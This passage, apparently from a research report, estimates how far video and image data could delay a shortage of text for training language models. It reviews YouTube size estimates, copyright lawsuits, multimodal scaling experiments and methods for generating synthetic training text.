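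The research firm Omdia, which also used sampling, more recently estimated that YouTube had 29 billion videos in December 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years (8.8 trillion seconds), according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was about 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds each, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. The number of videos roughly doubled between the two estimates but their total length hardly changed, partly because Shorts, which last at most three minutes, now make up over 90% of new uploads. The estimates also come from different samples, so the small difference in total length is not a reliable measure of growth.

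YouTube says people now upload more than 20 million videos a day. If the older figure of 500 hours of video uploaded a minute still holds, the average new video lasts about two minutes, and the total length of video on YouTube grows by about 11% a year. Training sets have grown much faster, by 140% a year.

All three methods of estimating YouTube's total length give between 8.6 and 9.5 trillion seconds. How many text tokens a second of video is worth is far less certain, and Epoch AI's range is 2 to 290. At 2 tokens a second, all of YouTube is worth 18 trillion tokens, about half the size of Qwen3's training set. At 290, it is worth 2,600 trillion, five times the text on the indexed web.

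### How long video would postpone the shortage

Suppose that every video and image token were worth as much to a language model as a text token. With 510 trillion tokens of web text and V trillion tokens from video and images, the shortage would come later by

t = ln(1 + V/510) / ln(2.4) years,

where 2.4 is the yearly growth factor of training sets. The published figures of Villalobos and colleagues give V = 1,650, which multiplies the stock by 4.2 and buys about 1.6 years. The other estimates give:

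| Estimate | V (trillions of tokens) | Stock multiplied by | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, as published | 1,650 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, with 30 tokens for each second of video | 4,350 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 400 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| YouTube alone, December 2025, at 30 tokens a second | 265 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Even by the highest estimate, video would delay a 2028 shortage only until about 2031. A stock a hundred times as large as the web's text would last a little over five years longer.

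These delays are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that developers can get all the video, that as large a share of it is good enough for training as for text, and that training repeatedly on the same video helps as much as training repeatedly on the same text. The most important assumption is that a language model learns as much from a video token as from a text token, which is a separate question about transfer. If a video or image token were worth a tenth of a text token, the 1.6-year delay would shrink to four months.

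However, people can produce extra video far more easily than extra text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce 1,000 times as much video as the web then held. On the same assumption of equal value, that would postpone the shortage by about nine years. But much of the footage would show empty corridors and parked cars, so the assumption is even harder to believe here than for YouTube.

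### Redundancy, computation and missing descriptions

Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical. In an interview filmed with a fixed camera, the second minute shows the same two people in the same chairs as the first. Video compression stores mainly what changes between frames, so file sizes indicate how much this repetition matters. By Epoch AI's figures, a high-resolution photograph takes about 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video about 1 gigabyte. That is 0.28 megabytes a second, about a seventh of the photograph. If a photograph is worth 30 text tokens, a second of video is worth about 4, hardly more than the speech alone. Compression also throws away detail, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 30 tokens a second is too high for ordinary footage.

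The model still has to process every token the encoder produces, and training on a token from a picture of a wall takes as much computation as training on one from a novel. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, all of YouTube comes to about 2,300 trillion tokens. Under the compute-optimal rule, training on that many would take 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations, 30 times the computation at which Villalobos and colleagues expect text to run out. If training computation grows fourfold a year, developers would need another two and a half years to reach that level. With the compact encoder, YouTube shrinks to about 280 trillion tokens and the computation to 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations, which is within the range of the text forecast. But 32 tokens cannot preserve small print or a distant face as well as 1,024 can, so the compact encoder loses some of the detail that made video attractive.

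Video also rarely comes with a description of what happens in it. A cook on camera may say "now add this" without naming the ingredient, while a written recipe names each ingredient and step. Titles and tags help little. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) found in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube's data does not consistently give even a video's language, so they had to run speech-recognition software on the audio to identify it. A developer can have a model write descriptions, but those are synthetic data and contain that model's mistakes.

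### Transcripts and access

The easiest way to use video for a language model is to train it on the transcripts alone. If somebody spoke during every second of YouTube, the transcripts would come to about 28 trillion tokens. The true number is lower, because many videos contain only music or no speech. Podcasts would add about a trillion, based on the 143 million episodes, averaging 40 minutes, that Epoch AI cites. Adding 28 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text would delay running out of data by three weeks. If all the transcripts were good enough for training, adding them to the roughly 100 trillion tokens of text that meet that standard would delay it by a little over three months.

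Developers seem to have started using video transcripts early. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, its speech-recognition program, and trained GPT-4 on the text. A million hours of continuous speech is about 11 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 13 trillion that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. If the report is right, the transcripts added so little text that they can have mattered only for what they contained, such as lectures and natural conversation.

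The video creator David Millette has brought proposed class actions against OpenAI and Google, accusing them of secretly transcribing millions of videos (MLex's *Litigation over YouTube user claims around transcribing videos to train AI*). In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the state-law claims against OpenAI, which the plaintiffs had stopped defending (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). The case against OpenAI was still listed as pending in late August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026).

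Newer suits concern how companies obtained the videos. American law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), three YouTube creators accuse the chip maker Nvidia of bypassing such measures to download millions of videos. They sued OpenAI on the same ground in April 2026. A company might still be liable on this claim even if a court ruled that training on copyrighted work is lawful. ByteDance (2026), which founded TikTok and is another defendant, argues that the creators have no standing to bring the claim. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the case against it, and the creators opposed that request in August 2026 (Ted Entertainment, *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

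In April 2026 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss a similar claim, in which Sony Music alleges that Uncharted Labs, the maker of the music generator Udio, circumvented YouTube's protections. According to the law blog internetcases, the court found the claim plausible but left open how the law classifies YouTube's measures until it has more facts about how they work.

Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies collecting videos to train AI. A new way of delivering video has also made the usual download tools unreliable. Google owns YouTube and does not need those tools. An Omdia analyst told IBC that YouTube's videos are the core of the video training data for Google's Gemini models. Google could therefore use far more of the 8.8 trillion seconds than its competitors, who would have to buy licences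 or risk being sued.

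## What models learn from video and images that helps elsewhere

Researchers can test whether a visual token helps a language model as much as a text token by training one model on both. If visual data can replace text, adding it should lower the model's loss on text, much as more text would. If it only adds other abilities, the model will get better at describing pictures or steering a robot, but its loss on text will stay the same. Most of the evidence suggests that visual data adds other abilities rather than replacing text, though pictures also seem to help with some written spatial reasoning problems.

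### Competition and synergy

An early large study of such mixtures came from Meta. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and images. They also trained models on pairs, such as speech with text, and described the results with a scaling law:

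loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β.

C is the most that training on both kinds of data together can help. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete for the same parameters and training. This competition shrinks as the model (N) and the two datasets (D₁ and D₂) grow, and once it falls below C, one joint model does better than two separate ones.

The scaling law predicted that a model trained on both speech and text would start to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did outperform them. For images and text, they only extrapolated.

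The law describes the average loss over both kinds of data, which limits its use for studying a text shortage. A model trained on both text and speech could beat two separate models because text helped it with speech, even if it got no better at text. Researchers have to measure the loss on text separately to find out whether other data can replace text.

### Text loss after adding video

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text, pictures and raw video in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The model learns from text by predicting the next token. It learns from pictures and video frames by diffusion, in which the researchers add noise to an encoded image and the model learns to remove it. They used one video frame a second and trained everything from scratch except the encoder, SigLIP 2, which had already learned from captioned pictures.

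The baseline model was trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. The others were trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video, captioned pictures, or a combination that also included videos of movement labelled with the actions taken. Text with raw video did slightly better than text alone on held-out pages from the same web collection. On Notes, an in-house collection that differed more from the training text, every mixture did worse than text alone. Of the mixtures, text with captioned pictures did worst on both collections.

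In Tong and colleagues' experiment, a video token was worth far less than a text token for predicting text. The models with extra data were trained on twice as many tokens as the text-only baseline, which takes about twice the computation. Tong and colleagues describe the result with raw video as matching that baseline. According to the formula in the Chinchilla paper, another 520 billion tokens of text would have lowered perplexity by nearly 4%. The Decoder's headline about the study called unlabelled video "the next massive training frontier" as text runs short, but for that to be right, video has to do more than avoid raising text loss.

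They attribute the harm from captioned pictures to captions being written differently from web pages. They compared three sets of captions and found that the ones least like the web text did the most damage. This seems plausible, but it can't explain all of the loss on Notes, because the model trained on raw video, which had no captions, also did worse there than the text-only model.

Whether training on pictures slightly helps or slightly hurts a model's performance on text seems to depend on how the model is built. In separate runs with 10²¹ operations, a model trained on text and pictures reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for text alone (lower is better). In the same comparison using a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, perplexity was 12.3 with pictures and 12.0 without.

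Giving text and vision separate layers helps both. In one comparison it cut text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, so at least some of the competition between text and vision comes from sharing parameters. When the division of experts was learned during training, most experts specialised in text, especially in the early layers. Separation protects the model's text ability but may also limit how much that ability gains from vision.

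### Interference and repetition

Other researchers have found more interference. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, pictures and audio, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. Their law multiplies the effective amount of text by

exp(v × h),

where h is the share of pictures in the training data and v measures how much pictures help with text. A positive v means that pictures act like extra text, and a negative v means that they take some of its value away. They found that text and pictures interfere with each other, while audio does hardly any harm to either.

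This conflicts with Tong and colleagues' claim that competition is largely avoidable. The results may differ because the teams represented pictures differently. Khandelwal and colleagues turned pictures into tokens from a fixed list and trained the model to predict them as it predicts words, whereas Tong and colleagues used diffusion and an encoder that had already learned what pictures show. Khandelwal and colleagues also used captioned pictures and no raw video, so differences in the captions could explain part of the interference. Neither team found that visual data could replace a large amount of text.

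Adding visual data to a finished text model can be riskier. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a text-only model with 8.3 billion parameters on another 50 billion tokens, of which only 10 billion were text. Its loss on text jumped and did not settle. When 40 billion of the 50 billion tokens were text, the loss stayed close to the scaling law's prediction.

Khandelwal and colleagues' results on repetition also affect estimates of how long video would last. At every model size, five passes through 5 billion tokens of pictures helped less than one pass through about 15 billion different tokens. They conclude that repeating pictures or audio more than twice adds almost nothing. For text, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies that five passes are worth about as much as one pass through 4.5 times as much unique text.

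If developers can usefully repeat text four times but visual data only twice, the visual stock counts for half as much, and the estimated delay from video and images falls from 1.6 to 1.1 years. The lower estimate still doesn't account for how little a model learns about text from a visual token. Video seems unlikely to tolerate repetition better than still images, because its neighbouring frames are already so similar.

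### The computation needed to match a text-only model

Wu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent more directly measured the drawbacks of adding pictures in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026). They trained models of six sizes, using up to 3 billion parameters for each token, on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of web pictures with their captions or surrounding text. The models received the pictures as small patches, without a ready-made encoder, and learned to predict only the text.

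The team worked out how much computation each mixture needed to reach the same loss on plain text as a model trained on text alone:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Computation spent on plain text | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% less | 4.7% more |
| 20 | 8.5% less | 9.8% more |
| 30 | 10.1% less | 16.9% more |

The mixed models needed less computation on plain text, so they seem to save a little text. Their total computation always rose, however, because they also had to process the pictures and captions. A developer who cares only about text and has enough of it would do better without the pictures, but one who has run out of text and still has computing power might accept the extra computation.

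The saving in text is smaller than the saving in computation. The team found that the best number of text tokens grows only as computation to the power of about 0.35, so 10.1% less computation on text corresponds to under 4% fewer text tokens. To save that text, the developer has to add multimodal tokens equal to nearly 30% of the original amount of text, so each multimodal token replaces roughly an eighth of a text token. At that rate, the published stock of video and images would postpone the shortage by less than five months. Even this estimate assumes that the rate holds for amounts far larger than the team tested.

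### Replacing pictures with blank padding

The multimodal tokens included captions and surrounding text as well as pictures, so the July paper's results don't show which of them helped. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, removed the pictures and kept everything else. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, giving one model the pictures and the other blank padding of the same length. They used 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion multimodal tokens, the same amounts as in the largest July mixture.

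Removing the images changed the loss on plain text by between −0.095% and +0.128%, averaging −0.006%. The best balance between model size and data also barely changed. Average scores on 15 language tests, including knowledge, mathematics, coding and logic, were similar with and without images at every model size. The models trained with images did somewhat better on coding and commonsense reasoning, but the team trained each model only once, so small differences in single categories may be due to chance.

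The pictures did help the models predict the text that came with them. Without pictures, the loss on this text was about 3% higher at the smallest amount of computation and 8% higher at the largest. This is expected, since a caption is easier to predict when the model can see the picture. But it shows that the models learned to use the pictures, so a failure to learn from them doesn't fully explain why they had no effect on plain text.

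Together, the two papers suggest that the saving in the July paper came from the captions, though neither tested this directly. If the pictures had produced a 10% saving in computation, removing them should have raised the loss on plain text by roughly 0.3 to 0.7%, judging by the curve in the October paper, but the largest change was 0.128%. The other possibility is that longer training on mixed data helped in some way that depended on neither the pictures nor the captions. A run with the captions alone, without pictures or padding, would distinguish these two explanations.

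If the inference is right, the apparent saving would help little with a shortage of text. People wrote most of the captions and surrounding passages, so these are part of the same limited supply, and developers could collect them without training on the pictures.

Both papers used still images. Video also shows how things move and how one event leads to another, so a model might learn more from it. The models also weren't trained to predict images, so their training depended less on learning how scenes are put together. Tong and colleagues trained their model to predict video frames, and the benefit for text was still marginal, but they used only one frame a second, which hides most fast movement. Nobody has yet run the padding experiment on video.

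### Written problems about space

Average scores can hide gains in particular skills. Spatial reasoning is a plausible one, because a picture shows where everything is at once, while a text has to describe each position in turn. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the same pairs of models 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. The largest model scored 44.3% after training with pictures and 39.9% after training with padding.

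Pictures helped at five of the six model sizes, by 3.6 points for the second-smallest model but only about 1.2 points for two much larger ones. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance. More training helped much more than pictures did. The largest padding model's score rose from 20.8% to 39.9% as its training went from 25 billion to 325 billion tokens, so models can learn a great deal about space from text alone.

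The most consistent gains came in finding objects, following routes and planning moves. In one planning test, the model gets a description of blocks on a table and must list the moves that would build a certain tower. An answer counts only if every move is legal and the tower is complete. The largest model solved 27.6% of these problems with pictures and 21.0% without. For towers of five or more blocks, the figures were 16.6% and 13.0%.

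The mistakes also differed. The model trained with padding wrote a plan that obeyed the rules but stopped before the tower was finished in 1,121 of its 1,964 answers. The model trained with pictures did this only 523 times, but it broke a rule more often (882 times against 427), frequently by trying to pick up a block that had another on top. Pictures may have helped the model keep track of the finished tower without teaching it which moves are possible. The team found this suggestive but did not identify a mechanism.

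Pictures helped much less with physical common sense. The test is to choose which of two methods would work for an everyday job, and pictures made almost no difference on average over the course of training. This fits poorly with the argument that text leaves out the physical world and pictures supply it. Perhaps people have written down enough everyday physics for a language model to pass such a test, or perhaps the missing information is in movement, which still pictures do not show.

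The July experiments also found gains in spatial reasoning on written mazes and maps, but they compared text alone with text plus captioned pictures. The padding experiment is better evidence because both models read the same words. It is the clearest case so far of visual training improving a skill that a model uses entirely in text. The gain is narrow, and a developer might get the same improvement more cheaply from program-generated text about positions and routes.

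### Questions about pictures

The benefits are larger when the task is visual. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned pictures or plain text. All the mixed models answered questions about pictures better than the first model, despite training on a fifth as much question-and-answer data.

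Unlabelled video helped, which is useful for developers who cannot describe every clip, but plain text helped too. The experiment is therefore better evidence for variety in training than for video in particular. Text also made the model better at generating pictures, while pictures had little effect on its text. Most of the transfer in these experiments went from language to vision, but developers who are short of text need transfer from vision to language.

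Raw video has a further limitation when a task depends on combining what is seen with what is said. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) studied this with small models that classify pictures, sounds and sentences. In one test, the model sees one digit, hears another and has to give the last digit of their sum, which neither digit alone helps to predict. The models learned the sum only from examples that contained both the picture and the sound, however many separate pictures and sounds they also received.

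Learning also began abruptly, with the models doing no better than guessing until they had enough paired examples. They needed at least about 2,900 pairs in the digit test and typically about 2,550 in a harder test with two photographs and a sentence about them. Separate examples were more useful when the models had more pairs. In one test, 124,000 extra questions without pictures lowered the loss by 0.92 with 128 pairs and by 1.20 with about 4,000.

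These tasks were simple, and a large model may need a very different number of pairs. But the pattern fits Tong and colleagues' results, in which unlabelled video improved a model that also trained on questions about pictures. Developers might therefore get a lot from YouTube footage without descriptions if they also have enough video with accurate descriptions.

### Navigation with little special training

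Tong and colleagues also tested whether video teaches a model to predict the results of its actions. The model receives four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, then generates the next view. To plan a route, a program takes 120 sequences of movements, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and picks those whose final view is closest to a picture of the goal. It repeats this to improve the sequences.

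A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Captioned pictures and plain text also helped, but video helped most. In a further experiment with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive when navigation data made up 1% of the total, and raising that share added almost nothing.

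This is good evidence that general video can replace most of the specialised data for this task, which is valuable because robot recordings are expensive and scarce. But 1% of 200 billion is 2 billion tokens, or several million frames, including any repeats. The test also involved fairly simple movements through places like those in the navigation data, so it does not show that 1% would be enough for a robot that has to handle tools.

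The same model could follow a written request to "get out of the shadow!", which it had never seen as a navigation command. The paper gives this as an example rather than a measured result. It suggests how the two kinds of data might work together, with language helping the model interpret the request and video helping it predict what would happen next.

### How fast visual learning uses up data

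Better visual abilities may require a great deal of visual data. Tong and colleagues estimated how the best model size and number of tokens grow with computation C:

| Design and kind of data | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Standard model, vision | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| Mixture of experts, text | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
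| Mixture of experts, vision | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |

With 100 times the computation, a standard model trains best on about 11 times as many text tokens and about 18 times as many visual tokens. The gap is wider when measured against model size. As a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the best ratio of visual data to text rises 14-fold, and by a trillion parameters it has risen 51-fold. The developer then has to give the model too little visual data or train it on more text than is efficient. A mixture of experts halves the difference between the scaling exponents for text and vision, because it increases the amount of text the model needs while the model still needs about the same amount of visual data.

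Khandelwal and colleagues found no such difference. In their experiments, model size and data needed to grow together for both text and pictures. The visual exponents therefore seem to depend on how a developer encodes pictures and measures the loss, and extending them to a trillion parameters is very speculative.

If Tong and colleagues are right, models trained on video will use up the available video faster than today's language models use up text.

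### Robots that learn from video

A system can also learn from video without generating pictures. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, hides parts of a video and predicts an abstract description of what is missing. The description leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, about 0.04% of Omdia's estimate for YouTube.

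This first stage contained no robot commands, so the model could learn how scenes change but not how a robot's movements change them. The researchers then added a second stage with about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To carry out a task, the system predicts the results of possible movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It takes one step and then plans again.

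Meta tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts. The researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one, and results depended on where they put the camera. Even so, learning to move unfamiliar objects in a new room from 62 hours of robot recordings is impressive. As in the navigation result, the model learned most of what it needed from ordinary video, and a small amount of specialised data connected that learning to actions.

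V-JEPA 2's success with robots is of limited use for a language model, though. The experiments don't show that V-JEPA 2 would make a model better at mathematics or law.

### Solving visual problems by generating video

Video generators may have learned more general skills, as Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a picture and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as the answer. For a maze, the instruction was to move a marker to the exit without crossing the walls. They generated more than 18,000 videos for tasks ranging from finding the outlines of objects to completing symmetrical patterns, and did not train Veo 3 for any of these tasks.

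Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2, counting the best of ten attempts at each maze. A user who made only one attempt would see a lower success rate, and a user who made ten would have to recognise which was right.

It is also unclear where Veo 3's solutions came from. A language model rewrites the user's instructions before Veo 3 receives them, so it could have contributed some of the reasoning. This is less likely because the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, could not reliably solve several of the key tasks from the picture alone. However, they could not rule out that the training videos contained similar puzzles, since people post videos of mazes being solved.

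If the result holds up, video generators have gained broad visual skills, much as language models gained broad skills from unsorted text. Video generators could also supply practice environments for other models, but the tasks in this study had only visual inputs and outputs.

### Whether video models learn physics

A model that has learned how the world works should predict what happens in situations unlike those in its training videos. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) tested this with simple simulations in which the correct answer is known exactly. The researchers trained video generators on up to 3 million clips of balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or flew in an arc.

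The models were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range they had trained on. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more clips solved the problem. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. When shown a familiar shape in a colour that had always belonged to another shape in training, they kept the colour and changed the shape.

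These generators were small and were trained only on simulated clips, so the result may not apply to a system such as Veo 3. A test using real footage gives some reason to doubt larger systems too. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed events such as collisions and spilling liquids. They gave the beginning of each video to several commercial and research models and compared the models' continuations with what happened. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones but was among the least accurate on physics. Realistic video is therefore poor evidence of physical understanding. Both studies are old for this field, and newer generators may do better.

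Kang and colleagues also found one kind of generalisation that did improve with data. They trained a model on scenes containing some combinations of objects and tested it on combinations it hadn't seen. When the model trained on clips from 6 combinations, 67% of its videos of unseen combinations broke the laws of physics, compared with 10% when it trained on clips from 60. The variety of the clips mattered more than their number. If the same is true of real video, another million hours of interviews and street scenes would teach a model little about physics, and developers would do better to find footage of events that are rare in the videos they already have.

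## How synthetic text is made and where its information comes from

Video seems to add little to what a model can do with text, so developers have to replace human writing mostly with synthetic text. Their methods for making it differ in what the generator starts from, such as a document, a topic or a problem with a known answer. This source material limits what a student, the model trained on the synthetic text, can learn.

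### Rephrasing, textbooks and EntiGraph

Rephrasing starts from an existing document. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite web passages of up to 300 tokens in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and scholarly, or as questions and answers. Longer passages often lost information when rewritten. The researchers then trained another model on equal parts of original and rewritten text, because a model that never sees typos may struggle with what real users type. The prompts are short. For the scholarly style, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) asks for language "that only an erudite scholar will understand". A small model is good enough for rephrasing because the original document already contains the facts.

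A generator that writes textbooks gets only a topic, so it has to supply the facts itself. The hard part is getting varied text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on Microsoft's phi-1 coding model, warns that simply asking for a textbook or a set of exercises produces the same few concepts with minor changes. Developers therefore vary the prompts. For phi-1.5, the next model, they chose 20,000 topics and added samples of web text to the prompts, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). This produced about 20 billion tokens, or a million per topic. The experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used random keywords from Common Crawl instead. A prompt in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) combines a topic, a subtopic, keywords and a type of reader, and asks for three to five increasingly detailed passages followed by a multiple-choice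 question.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model the contents of a small collection it had learned little about, made up of 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. A language model first reads a document and lists its entities, which are the important people, places, objects and concepts. The model then gets the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they are related. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short text can yield many different essays. Using GPT-4, the team produced 455 million tokens, 350 for every source token.

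To see how the three methods differ, take this invented passage:

> Marlow Fell built a dam in 1911. The reservoir behind it holds 6 million cubic metres of water and flooded Ada Finch's mill. Finch spent the compensation on a cannery at the coast.

| Method | What the generator receives | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, Wikipedia style | The passage | "The Marlow Fell dam, built in 1911, created a reservoir of 6 million cubic metres. It submerged a mill belonging to Ada Finch, who used her compensation to open a cannery on the coast." |
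| Textbook | The keyword "reservoir" and a reader aged 14 | "A reservoir stores water for dry months. If it holds 9 million cubic metres and a town uses 30,000 a day, it can supply the town for 300 days without rain." |
| EntiGraph | The passage and the entities "dam" and "cannery" | "The cannery owes its existence to the dam. The reservoir flooded Finch's mill, and the compensation paid for the cannery." |

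The rephrased version keeps every fact in the passage and adds none. The textbook version doesn't mention Ada Finch, and its facts about reservoirs come from the generator. EntiGraph's text states the connection between the dam and the cannery, which the passage only implies.

### Distillation and checked attempts

All these methods are also distillation if the generator is a stronger model than the student. In the simplest form of distillation, the developer collects questions, has the stronger model answer them and trains the student to reproduce the answers. The generator can also write a question for an existing answer. *Synthetic Data Trilogy* (Yang, 2025) describes back-translation, in which the generator receives a program from the web and writes a demanding request that the program would fulfil.

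A model can also produce its own training text if something checks its attempts. An early case is the Self-Taught Reasoner of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of written reasoning. The method is a cycle:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
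2. A program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. The researchers train the original GPT-J on the remaining attempts.
4. The improved model tries all the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The model learns nothing this way from questions it always gets wrong. For those, the researchers showed it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

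On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five choices per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% before training and 72.5% after training that included reasoning. When trained on the answers alone, it scored only 60.0%. On school mathematics problems, it scored 10.7% after training with reasoning, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone.

### The data processing inequality

One objection to training a model on its own output is that it cannot learn anything it did not already know. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues for a strong version of this objection. Training a model to match its own outputs makes it more consistent with itself, but it improves only if something other than those outputs determines which changes are good.

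The objection has a theorem behind it, the data processing inequality. In words, no processing of data can increase what the data reveal about their source. Let X be whatever the model should learn about, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X; D) is the average number of bits by which knowing D reduces the uncertainty about X. If D is the only thing in training that depends on X, then

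I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can count what D and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The bar means "for someone who already knows". The model adds no information about X for someone who already knows D, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. I(X; Z) therefore equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z), and I(X; D | Z) cannot be negative.

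Now suppose that the model at round t writes text and the next model trains only on that text. The same reasoning gives

I(X; Z at round t + 1) ≤ I(X; Z at round t).

Sampling at random does not help, because a random choice carries no information about X.

The theorem rules out a closed loop in which a model ends up with more information about the world than the model that generated its training data. If neither the model nor its documents contain the year of the Marlow Fell dam, generating more text will not reveal it. But a model can still learn from a generator that has more information than it does, and the theorem does not apply if new information enters along the way. The theorem also does not account for how hard the information is to use, so test scores could still rise. Defenders of synthetic data have a reply based on each of these three limits.

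### A generator that knows more than the student

A weak model can learn from text generated by a stronger one (distillation), and it usually learns faster this way than from web pages. The developer of the strongest model can't do this because there is no better model to learn from. Some distillation may also transfer less than it seems to. Yang notes that about 1,000 examples are enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions, or to make an instruction-following model reason at length, and he takes this to suggest that the models already had these abilities.

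Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, tried to put the generator's contribution into a formula. They treat the output as the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the generator. They define the information gain as

ΔI = H(M(p)) − I(h(e_p); M(p)).

M(p) is generator M's output for prompt p, H is entropy (average unpredictability), and h(e_p) is the part of the output that depends on the prompt. ΔI therefore measures how much of the output the prompt does not determine.

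Their main bound concerns the gap between the student's error on new examples from the same generator and its error on the examples it trained on:

expected gap ≤ exp(−(L/2) × log(1/η)) × √(2σ² × (−ΔI + B + H(e_M) + δ) / n).

Here n is the number of examples and L is the number of layers in the student. η, which is below 1, measures how much information each layer keeps, and σ measures how widely the loss varies. B is how much the student's parameters retain about the two parts of the output, H(e_M) is the entropy of the generator's part, and δ covers losses in prompting and editing. For the error on the real task, Gan and Liu add a term that grows with the difference between the synthetic text and the real task.

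They conclude that a larger information gain helps the student generalise. The bound supports this only weakly. Any information the prompt doesn't determine must come from the generator, so ΔI cannot exceed H(e_M), and the two terms can at best cancel. ΔI also measures unpredictability rather than truth, so adding random words would raise it too. And a small generalisation gap doesn't show that the student is capable, since it can do equally badly on training examples and new ones.

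The bound also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the prompt and the generator contribute separately, that the source documents reach the student only through the prompt, that extreme losses are rare, and that every layer loses information. The last assumption is doubtful for modern language models because they pass each layer's input on to the next layer.

Gan and Liu lacked the resources to test the theory on language models, so they used mixtures of bell curves. Synthetic data helped more when the real sample missed more of the true curves, and less when the generator had more irrelevant ones. But they built the generator by adding random curves to the true distribution, so unlike any generator a frontier developer has, it covered the whole task from the start.

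### Documents that bring in outside facts

EntiGraph is a better test of what documents contribute, because the models knew its source texts poorly. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the synthetic essays and then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without showing it the books. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the books while answering, so training on the essays achieved 80% of the gain from lookup. Training on the books themselves made the model worse. Training on rephrased versions raised accuracy much less than EntiGraph did, and the team stopped making them at 38 million tokens because the gains were so small.

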